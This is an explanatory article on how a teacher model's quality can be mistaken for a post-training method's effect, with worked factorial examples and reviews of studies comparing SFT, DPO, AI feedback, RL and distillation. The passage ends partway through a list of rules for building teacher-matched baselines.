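# Experimental controls for separating a post-training method's effect from the quality of its teacher model

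## How a teacher model's quality gets mistaken for a method's effect

Post-training turns a pretrained language model, which predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. It adjusts the model's weights using examples, rankings or rewards, with much less data than pretraining. Researchers usually test a new post-training method on a small open model, because small models cost less to train, and they often take the training data from a much stronger teacher model. When the small model improves, its final score alone can't show whether the cause was the new method, the teacher or both.

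A post-training study can involve models in four roles. The student is the model being trained. A teacher is a model whose outputs the student trains on or, more broadly, any model that supplies training signal. A critic ranks or scores responses to produce training labels. A judge scores the student in the final evaluation. One model can fill several roles in the same study. For example, *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 as teacher, critic and judge.

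### The basic training methods

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The researcher collects prompts $x$ with target responses $y$ and adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to make those responses more likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the student assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset. A lower loss means the student more closely imitates whatever is in $\mathcal{D}$.

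Preference training uses comparisons instead of targets. For each prompt there are two responses, a chosen one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on such pairs directly, without first fitting a separate reward model and then running reinforcement learning (RL) against it. The loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO) is

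$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_w - s_l)\big)\right], \qquad s_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, and $s_w$ and $s_l$ measure how much more likely the student makes the chosen and the rejected response than that reference does. The average runs over the pairs in $\mathcal{D}$, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss holds the student near the reference. Each update makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the student currently orders wrongly count for more. The reference is normally the student as SFT left it, so whoever wrote the SFT data still has a hand in the DPO run.

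In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a critic model supplies the preference labels instead of people. The labels can be used to train a reward model or used directly in DPO. Much of RLAIF's appeal is its low cost. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert estimates that a preference label costs one to ten dollars or more from a person and less than a cent from a model.

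In the strict sense of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution over next tokens. Today people usually use the term more loosely, to mean SFT on text $y$ that a stronger model wrote.

Neither loss has a term for where the data came from. The teacher affects training only through $\mathcal{D}$ and, in DPO, the reference model. A researcher can therefore change either the loss or the data while holding the other fixed. If an experiment changes both, the teacher's effect can be mistaken for the method's.

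### Where a stronger model can enter

People who think of distillation as copying answers tend to look for the teacher only in the SFT data. It can come in at six points:

- Demonstrations. The teacher writes the responses for SFT. For the reasoning model in Su, Pan and colleagues (2025), *Klear-Reasoner*, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote up to 16 responses per prompt, which gave 1.5 million training samples.
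- Preference labels. A critic decides which of two responses counts as chosen, or gives a score that serves as a reward.
- Prompts. A model expands a few seed questions into thousands, and so sets what the student practises and how hard it is.
- Critiques and filters. A model comments on drafts for the student to revise, or decides which examples stay in the dataset.
- The final judge. If the judge is the teacher, or a close relative, a student that has picked up the teacher's style may score well for the style.
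- The base model. Pretraining text may already contain answers from stronger models, before the experiment begins.

Another model's influence is easy to miss when it only filters the prompts. Su and colleagues followed SFT with an RL stage that used no teacher-written responses and based its rewards on checking answers and running test cases. But they had used DeepSeek-R1-0120, a model far larger than their 8-billion-parameter student, to pick out sound, solvable problems. It attempted each problem 16 times, and they kept a maths problem only if most of the attempts passed an automatic check.

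A teacher model can affect a result through more than one part of a method, and controlling for one part leaves the others uncontrolled. *From Outcomes to Strategies* (2026) describes a method for mathematical reasoning in which the SFT data for a 4-billion-parameter student came from a 397-billion-parameter teacher. When the researchers replaced that teacher with a 4-billion-parameter model, the average score over four maths benchmarks fell only from 60.24 to 59.66. This is decent evidence that the large model's demonstrations were not the main source of the method's gains. However, the preference data for the method's reward model still came from the large model, and the paper claims only low sensitivity to the SFT teacher.

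### Four cells and two ways to split a gain

$Y(m, t)$ is the final score of a student trained with method $m$ and teacher $t$. Two methods (plain SFT and a new one) and two teachers (one weak and one strong) give four possible experiments. The scores below are invented and leave out the run-to-run noise that a real study would have to measure.

| Invented scores | Weak teacher | Strong teacher |
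| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain SFT | 44 | 70 |
| New method | 53 | 74 |

The usual comparison takes two opposite corners of this table. The researcher runs the new method with the best teacher available and sets it beside an SFT baseline trained on an older public dataset, which a weaker model wrote. Nobody need intend any unfairness: the public dataset is simply what everyone else used as a baseline. (Sharma and colleagues found this mismatch, GPT-3.5 demonstrations against GPT-4 labels, behind most of the reported gains from AI feedback.) The apparent gain is 74 − 44 = 30. Adding and subtracting the score for SFT with the strong teacher splits it in two:

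$$Y(\text{new},\text{strong}) - Y(\text{SFT},\text{weak}) = \underbrace{Y(\text{new},\text{strong}) - Y(\text{SFT},\text{strong})}_{\text{method effect at the strong teacher: } 4} + \underbrace{Y(\text{SFT},\text{strong}) - Y(\text{SFT},\text{weak})}_{\text{teacher effect under SFT: } 26}$$

So the method accounts for 4 of the 30 points and the teacher for 26. Readers can't work this out from a paper that reports only the two corners, because the published gain would be 30 points whatever SFT with the strong teacher had scored. If it had scored 50, the method would have added 24 points. If it had scored 79, the method would have lowered the score by 5.

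The same total also splits through the other missing cell, the new method with the weak teacher:

$$Y(\text{new},\text{strong}) - Y(\text{SFT},\text{weak}) = \underbrace{Y(\text{new},\text{weak}) - Y(\text{SFT},\text{weak})}_{\text{method effect at the weak teacher: } 9} + \underbrace{Y(\text{new},\text{strong}) - Y(\text{new},\text{weak})}_{\text{teacher effect under the new method: } 21}$$

Now the method gets credit for 9 points and the teacher for 21. Both splits are correct, but they differ because the method adds 9 points with a weak teacher and 4 with a strong one. Statisticians call this difference of −5 an interaction. In this invented case, the gains from the new method and the better teacher partly overlap. Perhaps the method cleans up errors that the strong teacher doesn't make, or perhaps scores near 74 are close to the student's ceiling. A positive interaction would suggest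 that the method helps only when the teacher is good enough. The method has a single effect that holds for both teachers only if the interaction is zero.

I would report the method's effect separately for each teacher, with the teacher named, rather than average the two splits into a single figure of 6.5 points. Readers will train with a particular teacher, so the most useful number for them is the method's effect with that teacher.

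### How large the teacher effect is in practice

This problem would matter little if teachers were roughly interchangeable. Su and colleagues tested this directly, using SFT throughout. They had three teachers answer the same prompts from OpenThoughts3, a public dataset, and fine-tuned a student on each teacher's answers. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

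| Teacher | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench V5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B | 62.71 | 53.13 | 44.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0120 | 67.71 | 50.00 | 50.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 73.54 | 64.58 | 53.05 |

Switching from the teacher in the first row to the one in the last changes the student's scores by 10.8, 11.5 and 8.6 points. By comparison, 100 steps of the team's RL training, in its best setting, raised a student's AIME 2024 score by 5.9 points, from 73.51 to 79.37. An SFT loss on the student's own correct answers, included in that training, accounted for 1.2 of those points. Methods papers typically propose changes like this added loss, and a change of teacher could have an effect several times larger.

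The R1-0528 scores in the table come from what the paper calls an early-stage SFT model, so that student's training may have differed from the other two in more than the teacher. The comparison between QwQ-32B and R1-0120 doesn't have this problem, but its results are mixed. R1-0120 gives the better student on two benchmarks and the worse one on AIME 2025, by 3.1 points, or about one of that year's thirty problems. Su and colleagues conclude from the whole table that QwQ-32B is the weakest teacher and that stronger teachers make better students, which is more than the middle column supports.

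Other studies found exceptions to the general rule, with stronger or larger teachers producing weaker students. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), students trained on different teachers' answers to identical prompts scored from 19.7 to 22.8 on a benchmark called CL-bench. The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0, but its student scored the lowest. That student seems to have picked up the length of Kimi-K3's reasoning but not its performance. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers of 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often produced weaker students than QwQ-32B, the same model that comes last in two columns of the table above. Which teachers worked well depended on the student. In *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter student learned less from a 32-billion-parameter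 teacher than from teachers of 8 or 14 billion. This held at every setting in one set of experiments, with a single run per setting.

The teacher effect is therefore real, often large, and hard to predict from the teacher's own scores. A stronger teacher can even produce a worse student, so a researcher who gives the new method the most famous teacher and the baseline a lesser-known one may be unknowingly putting the new method at a disadvantage. Readers can't correct a published comparison by looking up how good the two teachers are, because the correction requires training the missing combination of method and teacher.

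### Why this matters for alignment

A company that wants a good small model can welcome a teacher effect as much as a method effect, because it can buy or build the teacher and the resulting model is better either way. Alignment researchers, however, often hope that a technique for making models honest, or for making them keep to a set of principles, will work on the most capable models. They try it on small models first because that is what they can afford. But as Lambert points out, a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to distil from.

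Suppose an 8-billion-parameter student becomes more honest after a new kind of training on data written by a frontier model that had already been trained to be fairly honest. If most of the gain is distillation, the experiment shows that a small model can copy good behaviour from a large one, but it gives little evidence about how to produce that behaviour in the large one. In the invented example, a frontier team that planned around the published 30 points would overestimate the method more than threefold if its true effect on their model were 9 points, and more than sevenfold if it were 4. Even those figures could mislead, because the "weak" teacher in a small-model experiment is often much better than the student too.

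A frontier model can still have a weaker teacher. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that weaker teachers can improve stronger students during pretraining, which the traditional view of distillation would rule out. Whether this also holds for a given alignment method has to be tested. Either way, a gain that depends on the teacher being better than the student disappears when no better teacher exists.

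### How laboratories use distillation in 2026

Frontier laboratories still routinely use distillation for its oldest purpose, turning their own models into smaller and cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee much the same. The biggest teacher is not always the best for this purpose. In *Ministral 3* (2026), the French company Mistral got better small models in pretraining by distilling from its Mistral Small 3.1 than from the larger and more capable Mistral Medium 3.

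Some laboratories also train on outputs from other companies' models, though how much they gain is disputed. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek allegedly used some of these exchanges to have Claude grade answers against rubrics, which would make Claude a critic as well as a teacher. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert doubts that the grading had much effect because it involved so few samples. He thinks outside teachers matter mainly in SFT and the training just before it, and less each year as RL makes up a larger share of training.

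The newer practice needs no outside model. Training one model by RL on mathematics, then code, then other tasks tends to erode the earlier skills, so several laboratories now train a separate specialist for each domain and distil the specialists into one student. They mostly use on-policy distillation: the student writes a response, and the teacher supplies a signal at every token. In its common form the signal is

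$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which is positive where the teacher finds the student's token $y_t$ more likely than the student did. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), replaced its mixed RL stage with distillation from more than ten such teachers, and *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists Kimi K3, GLM-5 and MiMo-V2-Flash among the other models whose developers adopted the multi-teacher approach.

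These teachers are usually no bigger than the student. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) notes that most are checkpoints (saved copies) of the same base model, each trained further in one domain. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) started the student and all its teachers from one checkpoint, which scored 35.8 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. RL raised the software specialist's score to 51.2. Distilling the specialists into one student raised its score to 50.4, while plain SFT on their outputs reached 45.8. The student learned from a better model, but the developers had trained that model themselves from the student's own starting point, so a frontier laboratory could do the same.

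An earlier version of the model can also be the teacher. The final stage of post-training in *GLM-5* (2026) uses the checkpoints from the end of previous stages as teachers, to restore skills lost during later training. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, uses no separate teacher for its Composer 2.5 model. According to Lambert, a reviewing model checks the student's work against a list of common bugs and inserts a hint where it finds one. The student with the hint then acts as teacher for the same student without it. Teacher and student share all their weights, but the experiment is free of outside help only if the reviewer is no stronger than the student, because the hints can carry information from the reviewer.

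## Giving plain fine-tuning the same teacher

Most published comparisons omit plain SFT with the strong teacher that the new method relies on. To run this teacher-matched baseline, a researcher collects the teacher's answers to the same prompts and fine-tunes the student on them. If the new method can't beat this baseline, copying the teacher is enough to explain the gain.

Sharma and colleagues applied this control to AI feedback in early 2024. Several popular open models of the time had been trained with SFT on a public dataset generated largely by GPT-3.5, then with preference training on labels from a GPT-4 critic. The second stage seemed to bring large improvements, but it also introduced a better teacher model.

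### How the experiment worked

The prompts came from ShareGPT, a public collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues kept only the single-turn conversations, which left about 46,000 prompts, each with an answer from GPT-3.5. They then had GPT-4 and Claude answer the same prompts. The students were base models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

A student in the AI-feedback arm went through three steps:

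1. SFT on the teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts.
2. For each remaining prompt, the researchers paired one answer from the teacher with one from the fine-tuned student, and a critic (GPT-4 or Claude) picked the better of the two.
3. DPO on the resulting pairs.

Students in the SFT arm trained on the teacher's answers to all the prompts. The 10/90 split gave AI feedback most of the data and sacrificed little performance from SFT, because Llama 7B had gained almost nothing when the researchers raised its SFT data from 10% to 100% of the prompts. The pairing in step 2 is unusual because the student normally writes both answers. The researchers found that including a teacher answer produced better students, and they did so to test AI feedback under favourable conditions.

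They scored every student on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. A judge model compares the student's answer to each instruction with an answer from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the student wins. The judge was always the same model as the critic and used the same prompt template. Using one model for both jobs can bias the scores, most obviously in favour of students trained on that critic's preferences, so one would expect the feedback arm to do well.

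### The three comparisons

In the first comparison, GPT-3.5 was the teacher for both arms. AI feedback clearly outperformed plain fine-tuning, by more than 10 points in some cases, though Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's feedback. These results reproduced the published pattern.

Next, the researchers ran plain SFT on the critic's own answers. For every base model tested, students fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers matched or beat students fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers and then trained with GPT-4's feedback. The same happened when Claude replaced GPT-4.

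Finally, they used the critic as the teacher in the feedback arm too. With GPT-4 in both roles, the full pipeline added little or nothing to SFT on GPT-4's answers. With Claude in both roles, Llama 7B didn't improve in the feedback stage and ended up performing worse than the same model fine-tuned on all of Claude's answers.

These runs fill all four cells of the design in the previous section. The approximate counts below, calculated from the 10/90 split, show what each arm received from the stronger models.

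| Training arm | Teacher's answers | GPT-4's labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT, GPT-3.5 teacher | 46,000 as targets | none |
| Feedback, GPT-3.5 teacher | 4,600 as targets, 41,400 in pairs | 41,400 |
| SFT, GPT-4 teacher | 46,000 as targets | none |
| Feedback, GPT-4 teacher | 4,600 as targets, 41,400 in pairs | 41,400 |

The first comparison is between the second row and the first. GPT-3.5's answers stay the same and GPT-4's labels are added. The gain is real, but it can't be credited to GPT-4's quality or to the preference method alone, because both are introduced at once. The second comparison, between the third row and the second, changes both the model that writes the answers and the training method. The third comparison is the cleanest. Both arms get a GPT-4 answer to every prompt, and one also gets 41,400 labels and trains with DPO. The difference between them is the method's effect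 with the strong teacher, and it was close to zero.

Even the third comparison tests a narrow form of AI feedback. In each pair, GPT-4 chose between its own answer and one from a much smaller model, and presumably chose its own most of the time. A label that is easy to predict gives the student little information. DPO on such pairs mostly trains the student to write more like GPT-4 and less like itself, which is close to what SFT on GPT-4's answers already teaches.

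### Two probes of the result

Sharma and colleagues tried to find out why feedback hadn't done better, starting with Llama 7B. The model might have written poor answers, leaving little worth learning in its preference pairs. To test this, they swapped its preference data with Mistral 7B's, so that each student trained on pairs built from the other's answers.

| AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Pairs from Llama 7B | Pairs from Mistral 7B |
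| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 7B trained | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B trained | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Changing the student moves the score by 23.5 points in both columns, while changing the pairs moves it by 2.6 points in both rows. The smaller difference could be chance, since the standard errors are between 1.6 and 1.8 points. Those errors are calculated from 805 win-or-lose instructions and don't cover variation between training runs. The researchers concluded that the base model limits how much a student gains from preference training more than the answers the student happened to explore do.

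I think the swap supports a weaker conclusion. If these pairs followed the study's usual scheme, GPT-3.5 wrote one answer in every pair in both datasets, so the swap changed only the source of the other, student-written answer. It shows that this source mattered little, but not whether a student would benefit from pairs in which both answers are better.

The second probe is a toy model of the two methods. In a bandit problem, the learner picks one action and receives a reward for it, with no further steps. This bandit has 100 actions, which stand for possible answers. The teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile of true reward and the student's on the 40th. For SFT, the researchers fitted a policy to 500,000 of the teacher's actions. For AI feedback, they drew 500,000 pairs of the student's actions, labelled them using the true reward, fitted a reward function $r$ to the labels, and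 calculated the best resulting policy exactly:

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_s(a)\,\exp\!\big(r(a)/\beta\big), \qquad \beta = 0.1$$

Here $\pi_s(a)$ is the probability that the original student picks action $a$. Imitation produced the higher average reward, although its choices varied more. Feedback improved the student, but it still performed much worse than the teacher.

The formula shows where the limit comes from. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the student picks an excellent action once in a million tries. If that action's reward is 0.4 above the student's usual choices, the exponential raises its relative probability by a factor of $e^{4}$, or about 55. The student would still pick it only about 55 times in a million. The action would also appear in only about one in 500,000 pairs, too rarely to fit its reward. A smaller $\beta$ would favour high rewards more strongly, but, as Sharma and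 colleagues point out, it would also lead the student to exploit errors in the fitted reward function.

The result could also reverse in the toy bandit model. If the student already produces some actions above the 80th percentile, preference training can find and reinforce them, and the student can surpass the teacher, whereas imitation could at best match it. Imitation's advantage in the bandit therefore depends on how far the teacher is ahead of the student, and doesn't show that imitation is better in general.

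The bandit doesn't quite match the experiment it is meant to explain. In the bandit, the student proposes both actions in a pair, and the paper attributes the student's failure to a lack of good responses to reinforce. In the language-model runs, every pair contained a teacher's answer. When GPT-4 was the teacher, the preference data contained many good responses, but feedback still added almost nothing.

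### A formula for what DPO learns from such pairs

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, offer a better explanation of that case. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution that the chosen responses come from and $\pi_l$ the distribution of the rejected ones, and assume that the two are drawn independently. Given two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, the log-odds that $a$ is the chosen one are

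$$\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}$$

DPO is a logistic regression whose prediction for these log-odds is $\beta(s_a - s_b)$, where $s$ is the log-ratio between the student and the reference model. The loss is lowest when the prediction is right for every pair, which requires

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

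If the reference model generates all the rejected responses, so that $\pi_l = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta = 1$, the right-hand side reduces to $\pi_w$. DPO can then at best reproduce the distribution of the chosen responses, which is also the target of SFT on those responses.

The pairs in Sharma and colleagues' third comparison nearly fit this case, since GPT-4 wrote one side and the reference model wrote the other. But the comparison used a $\beta$ of 0.05, which makes the exponent 20, so an exact solution would exaggerate every difference between GPT-4 and the student. Three epochs on a finite dataset may also end far from an exact solution. The formula explains why both arms were learning from GPT-4's answers, but it doesn't predict that they would reach the same score.

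Pan and colleagues also tested the idea experimentally. DPO's results hardly changed when they varied the quality of only the rejected responses, but rose consistently when they improved only the chosen ones. This fits the swap experiment, where the response that changed in each pair was probably usually the rejected one. It also means that a preference method that uses a strong model's answers as the chosen responses should always be compared with an SFT baseline trained on those same answers.

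### Limits of the 2024 study

The second comparison matched the prompts across both arms but not the use of GPT-4, which wrote about 46,000 full answers for the SFT arm and gave about 41,400 verdicts of a few words each for the feedback arm. The result shows that, for someone with access to GPT-4, its answers are at least as useful as its verdicts. Controlling for the amount of help from GPT-4 would require giving both arms the same budget for its use.

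The researchers also tuned SFT more than DPO. For SFT, they tried three learning rates, trained many of the models for up to nine epochs and kept the best checkpoint. For DPO, they used one learning rate and one value of $\beta$ for all models. The feedback arm started from a tuned SFT checkpoint, but more tuning of the DPO stage might have helped it.

All the scores come from AlpacaEval, which measures whether a judge likes the answers, so a student fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers could win there and still have got worse at something the benchmark doesn't measure. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes students that scored about 0.73 to 0.74 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, before fine-tuning. SFT on text from GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 lowered their scores to between 0.57 and 0.60, while SFT on text that the student had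 rewritten left them at 0.67 to 0.69. This comparison is observational, since the teachers differed in more than their distance from the student.

The models are also old. The GPT-4 version dates from March 2023, and the students predate current reasoning models. Training examples had at most 512 tokens, including the prompt. The experimental design is more likely to apply to current models than the effect sizes are.

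Sharma and colleagues attribute the gains from AI feedback "virtually entirely" to the gap between teacher and critic in their abstract, but later write that the gap is "partly" responsible. The third comparison supports something close to the stronger wording for these base models and this benchmark. It can't support that wording for preference pairs that a student writes alone, or for students close to the teacher's level.

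They still expected AI feedback to work if the preference data explored enough good responses and the critic's labels were accurate. They also warned against applying their result to human feedback, whose advantage over SFT they regard as well documented. Their explanation is that people are often better at judging answers than writing them, whereas a model like GPT-4 can write a long answer as easily as judge one. A person paid to write thousands of detailed answers may do it carelessly or lack the knowledge, yet still recognise the better of two. With human data, the critic is then better than the teacher even when both are the same person. Preference training also helped in the first comparison when the critic was better than the teacher.

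### Later evidence on SFT and preference training

Later studies have tested parts of this result, with mixed outcomes. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) reports a close parallel in code infilling, where a model fills a gap in the middle of a program. Each training pair contained a correct completion and a plausible wrong one written by a frontier model. SFT on the correct completions alone came within one point of the exact-match accuracy of ORPO, a preference method that used both completions. DPO on the same pairs collapsed, perhaps because it encouraged completions that ran on past the gap. Since SFT did not use the frontier models' wrong completions, they seem to have added little to training beyond the correct ones. The data had been carefully selected for difficulty, which may have helped SFT too.

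*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compares SFT on curated data with the same SFT followed by DPO. Assessors preferred the DPO version somewhat more often, but the difference wasn't statistically significant once the analysis accounted for there being three judgments on each prompt ($p = 0.166$). This result is compatible with either no benefit from DPO or a modest one.

Other results suggest that SFT is not always enough. In *Olmo 3* (2025), further SFT on the chosen responses lowered the student's scores, while DPO on pairs with the same chosen responses raised them. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, AI feedback from a labelling model no larger than the student beat an SFT baseline. Both results are consistent with the bandit model, in which imitation wins only when the teacher is much stronger than the student.

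### When the baseline has the better teacher

In the early work on AI feedback, the new method learned from a stronger model than the SFT baseline did. Research on reasoning models often has the opposite imbalance. SFT, the simpler method, copies a very strong model, while RL has no teacher. If SFT wins, the result doesn't by itself show that RL works poorly on small models, because the teacher may explain the difference.

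The best-known example is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek had trained R1, a model with several hundred billion parameters, largely by RL on problems with checkable answers. The company then made smaller models by fine-tuning open base models on 800,000 samples generated with R1. To test whether applying RL directly to a smaller model would work as well, it also trained one of those base models, Qwen2.5-32B, by RL alone.

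Their RL algorithm takes no text from another model. For each question the student writes a group of 16 answers. Each answer $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, mainly for being correct, and its advantage is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The run lasted more than 10,000 steps of 512 answers each, so the student learned from over five million of its own answers.

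| Qwen2.5-32B after | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RL alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| SFT on R1's samples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The distilled model wins on everything, by 25.6 points on AIME. In the notation of the four cells, the difference is

$$Y(\text{SFT},\text{R1}) - Y(\text{RL},\text{no teacher})$$

This comparison changes both the method and the teacher, so it can't rank SFT and RL as methods. It is the right comparison for someone who wants a good 32-billion-parameter model and can use R1, and it favours distillation. Ranking the methods would require SFT without R1, for example on the student's own correct answers, or RL with R1's help, for example starting from the distilled model. DeepSeek left the second experiment to other researchers, while noting that it could raise the scores substantially.

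The SFT arm also benefits indirectly from a great deal of RL, because SFT on R1's samples teaches the student reasoning that was learned through RL. During DeepSeek's first RL run on its large base model, the model's AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6 to 77.9, and R1's reasoning came from that run. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified search task. After ordinary SFT, the model needs exponentially long to find the answer, and RL teaches it to backtrack. SFT on the RL-trained model's traces then gives guarantees similar to those of RL. When distillation beats RL on a small model, the result may therefore show only that RL works better on a large model than on a small one.

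DeepSeek concluded that small models trained with the paper's RL need enormous computing power and may still fall short of distillation, and that progress beyond the existing frontier may still need stronger base models and more RL. To rule out pretraining on traces from reasoning models, DeepSeek also ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before the first public reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3 on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version, so RL did work on a small model without a teacher.

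Some later papers drop these qualifications. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes distillation as notably more effective than RL for small models. A plausible explanation is that if all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing, whereas a teacher's correct solution always gives it something to learn. But that benefit comes from having a teacher. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) goes further, concluding from DeepSeek's figures and a comparison by Mistral that distillation is "a necessary ingredient for strong performance at smaller scales".

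Whether RL or distillation scores higher can depend on the RL recipe. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates three public models built on the same Qwen2.5-32B base. Averaged over three maths benchmarks, a model trained with an RL recipe called DAPO scored 93.6, DeepSeek's distilled model scored 91.4, and a model trained with a simpler RL recipe scored 85.1. The two RL models are 8.5 points apart, so a single RL run can't show how RL in general compares with distillation. But all three benchmarks are fairly easy for these models, and DeepSeek's largest gaps were on AIME and LiveCodeBench, which this comparison leaves out.

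### Magistral's three training arms

Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) uses a more informative design. The company first trained Magistral Medium from its Mistral Medium 3 model by RL alone, with no traces from an existing reasoning model, which raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.8 to 73.6. It then trained Mistral Small 3, which has 24 billion parameters, in three ways: SFT on traces from Magistral Medium as the teacher, RL alone, and SFT followed by RL.

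| Score for a single answer | SFT on traces | RL alone | SFT, then RL | Gain from RL after SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 70.7 | +5.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 55.6 | 51.9 | 62.8 | +7.2 |
| MATH-500 | 93.2 | 95.4 | 95.9 | +2.7 |
| GPQA | 63.4 | 68.8 | 68.2 | +4.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.8 | +3.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 44.6 | 42.4 | 47.4 | +2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.3 | 6.1 | 6.4 | +1.1 |

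The first two columns repeat DeepSeek's comparison, with teacher and method changing together, but this time the results are roughly even, with RL alone scoring higher in four rows and SFT in three. *Scale or Reason?* cites averages of 60.71 for SFT and 58.91 for RL alone, but those include two more rows that take a majority vote over 64 answers, so AIME counts twice. Over the seven rows above, the averages are 54.2 and 53.8, which is too close to support calling distillation necessary.

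The third column allows two comparisons that DeepSeek's design didn't. When the student already has the teacher's traces, RL adds 5.3 points on AIME 2024, 7.2 on AIME 2025 and between 1.1 and 4.8 on the other benchmarks (third column against first). Mistral's researchers describe this gain as over 5 points across various benchmarks, but only the two AIME gains are that large. The traces add 4.9 points on AIME 2024 and 9.4 on LiveCodeBench v5 to a student that gets RL anyway, but lower its GPQA score by 0.6 (third column against second).

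With a score for the untrained student, one could fill in all four cells. The comparison doesn't include one, but elsewhere the same paper gives 32.2 on AIME 2024 as the starting score of a 24-billion-parameter model in another RL experiment. Taking that as a stand-in:

| AIME 2024 | Without RL | With RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without traces | 32.2 | 65.8 |
| With SFT on traces | 65.4 | 70.7 |

RL adds 33.6 points without the traces and 5.3 with them. The traces add 33.2 points without RL and 4.9 with it. The interaction is −28.3 points, so the two methods mostly supply the same improvement. The stand-in starting score of 32.2 may be too high, since it is above the score of the larger Mistral Medium 3 before its RL training, but a lower starting score would make the overlap larger. Measuring only the effect of RL on the distilled student would give about 5 points and miss most of what RL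 can do where no teacher exists.

The arms differ in other ways too. The SFT data included a large and varied set of extra prompts, while RL used a small set of hard problems. Mistral's researchers chose the SFT checkpoint that did best on AIME 2024, which may inflate the first column's score on that row. Other models also helped select the problems for "RL alone". Mistral Large 2 attempted each candidate maths problem 16 times, and the researchers discarded those it never solved or nearly always solved. A 24-billion-parameter model that had already been through RL then graded the whole set again. Together with format checks, this cut 699,000 problems to 38,000.

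Differences of a point or two between single training runs also mean little. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), RL runs on the same easy problems scored anywhere from 70.0% to 77.7%, though they differed only in their random seeds. The study compares RL with fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, so neither method uses traces from a stronger model. Adding harder problems to the training set, which earlier work had found to help RL, also improved the fine-tuned model by 3.7 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.0. The gain for RL was 4.4 points, but the runs varied too much to confirm it.

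## What must be held equal in a teacher-matched comparison

In several of the comparisons above, one arm had extra prompts, more careful tuning or longer training as well as a different method. A good teacher-matched baseline differs from the other arm only in the method.

### Building the baseline

1. Freeze the starting checkpoint and the prompts. Both arms start from the same saved copy of the student and train on the same list of prompts. If the method's pipeline rewrites some prompts and drops others, the baseline gets the final list too. Otherwise, better prompts or a better-prepared student will look like a better method. The exception is a method that consists of choosing prompts, where the baseline should get the original list.

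2. Log every teacher output that the method consumes. This includes rankings, critiques, rewritten prompts and discarded drafts as well as answers, with the number of calls and tokens for each. A method that keeps one answer in eight has used the teacher eight times per prompt, although the final dataset shows only one answer. Without a log, readers will credit the method with work that the teacher did.

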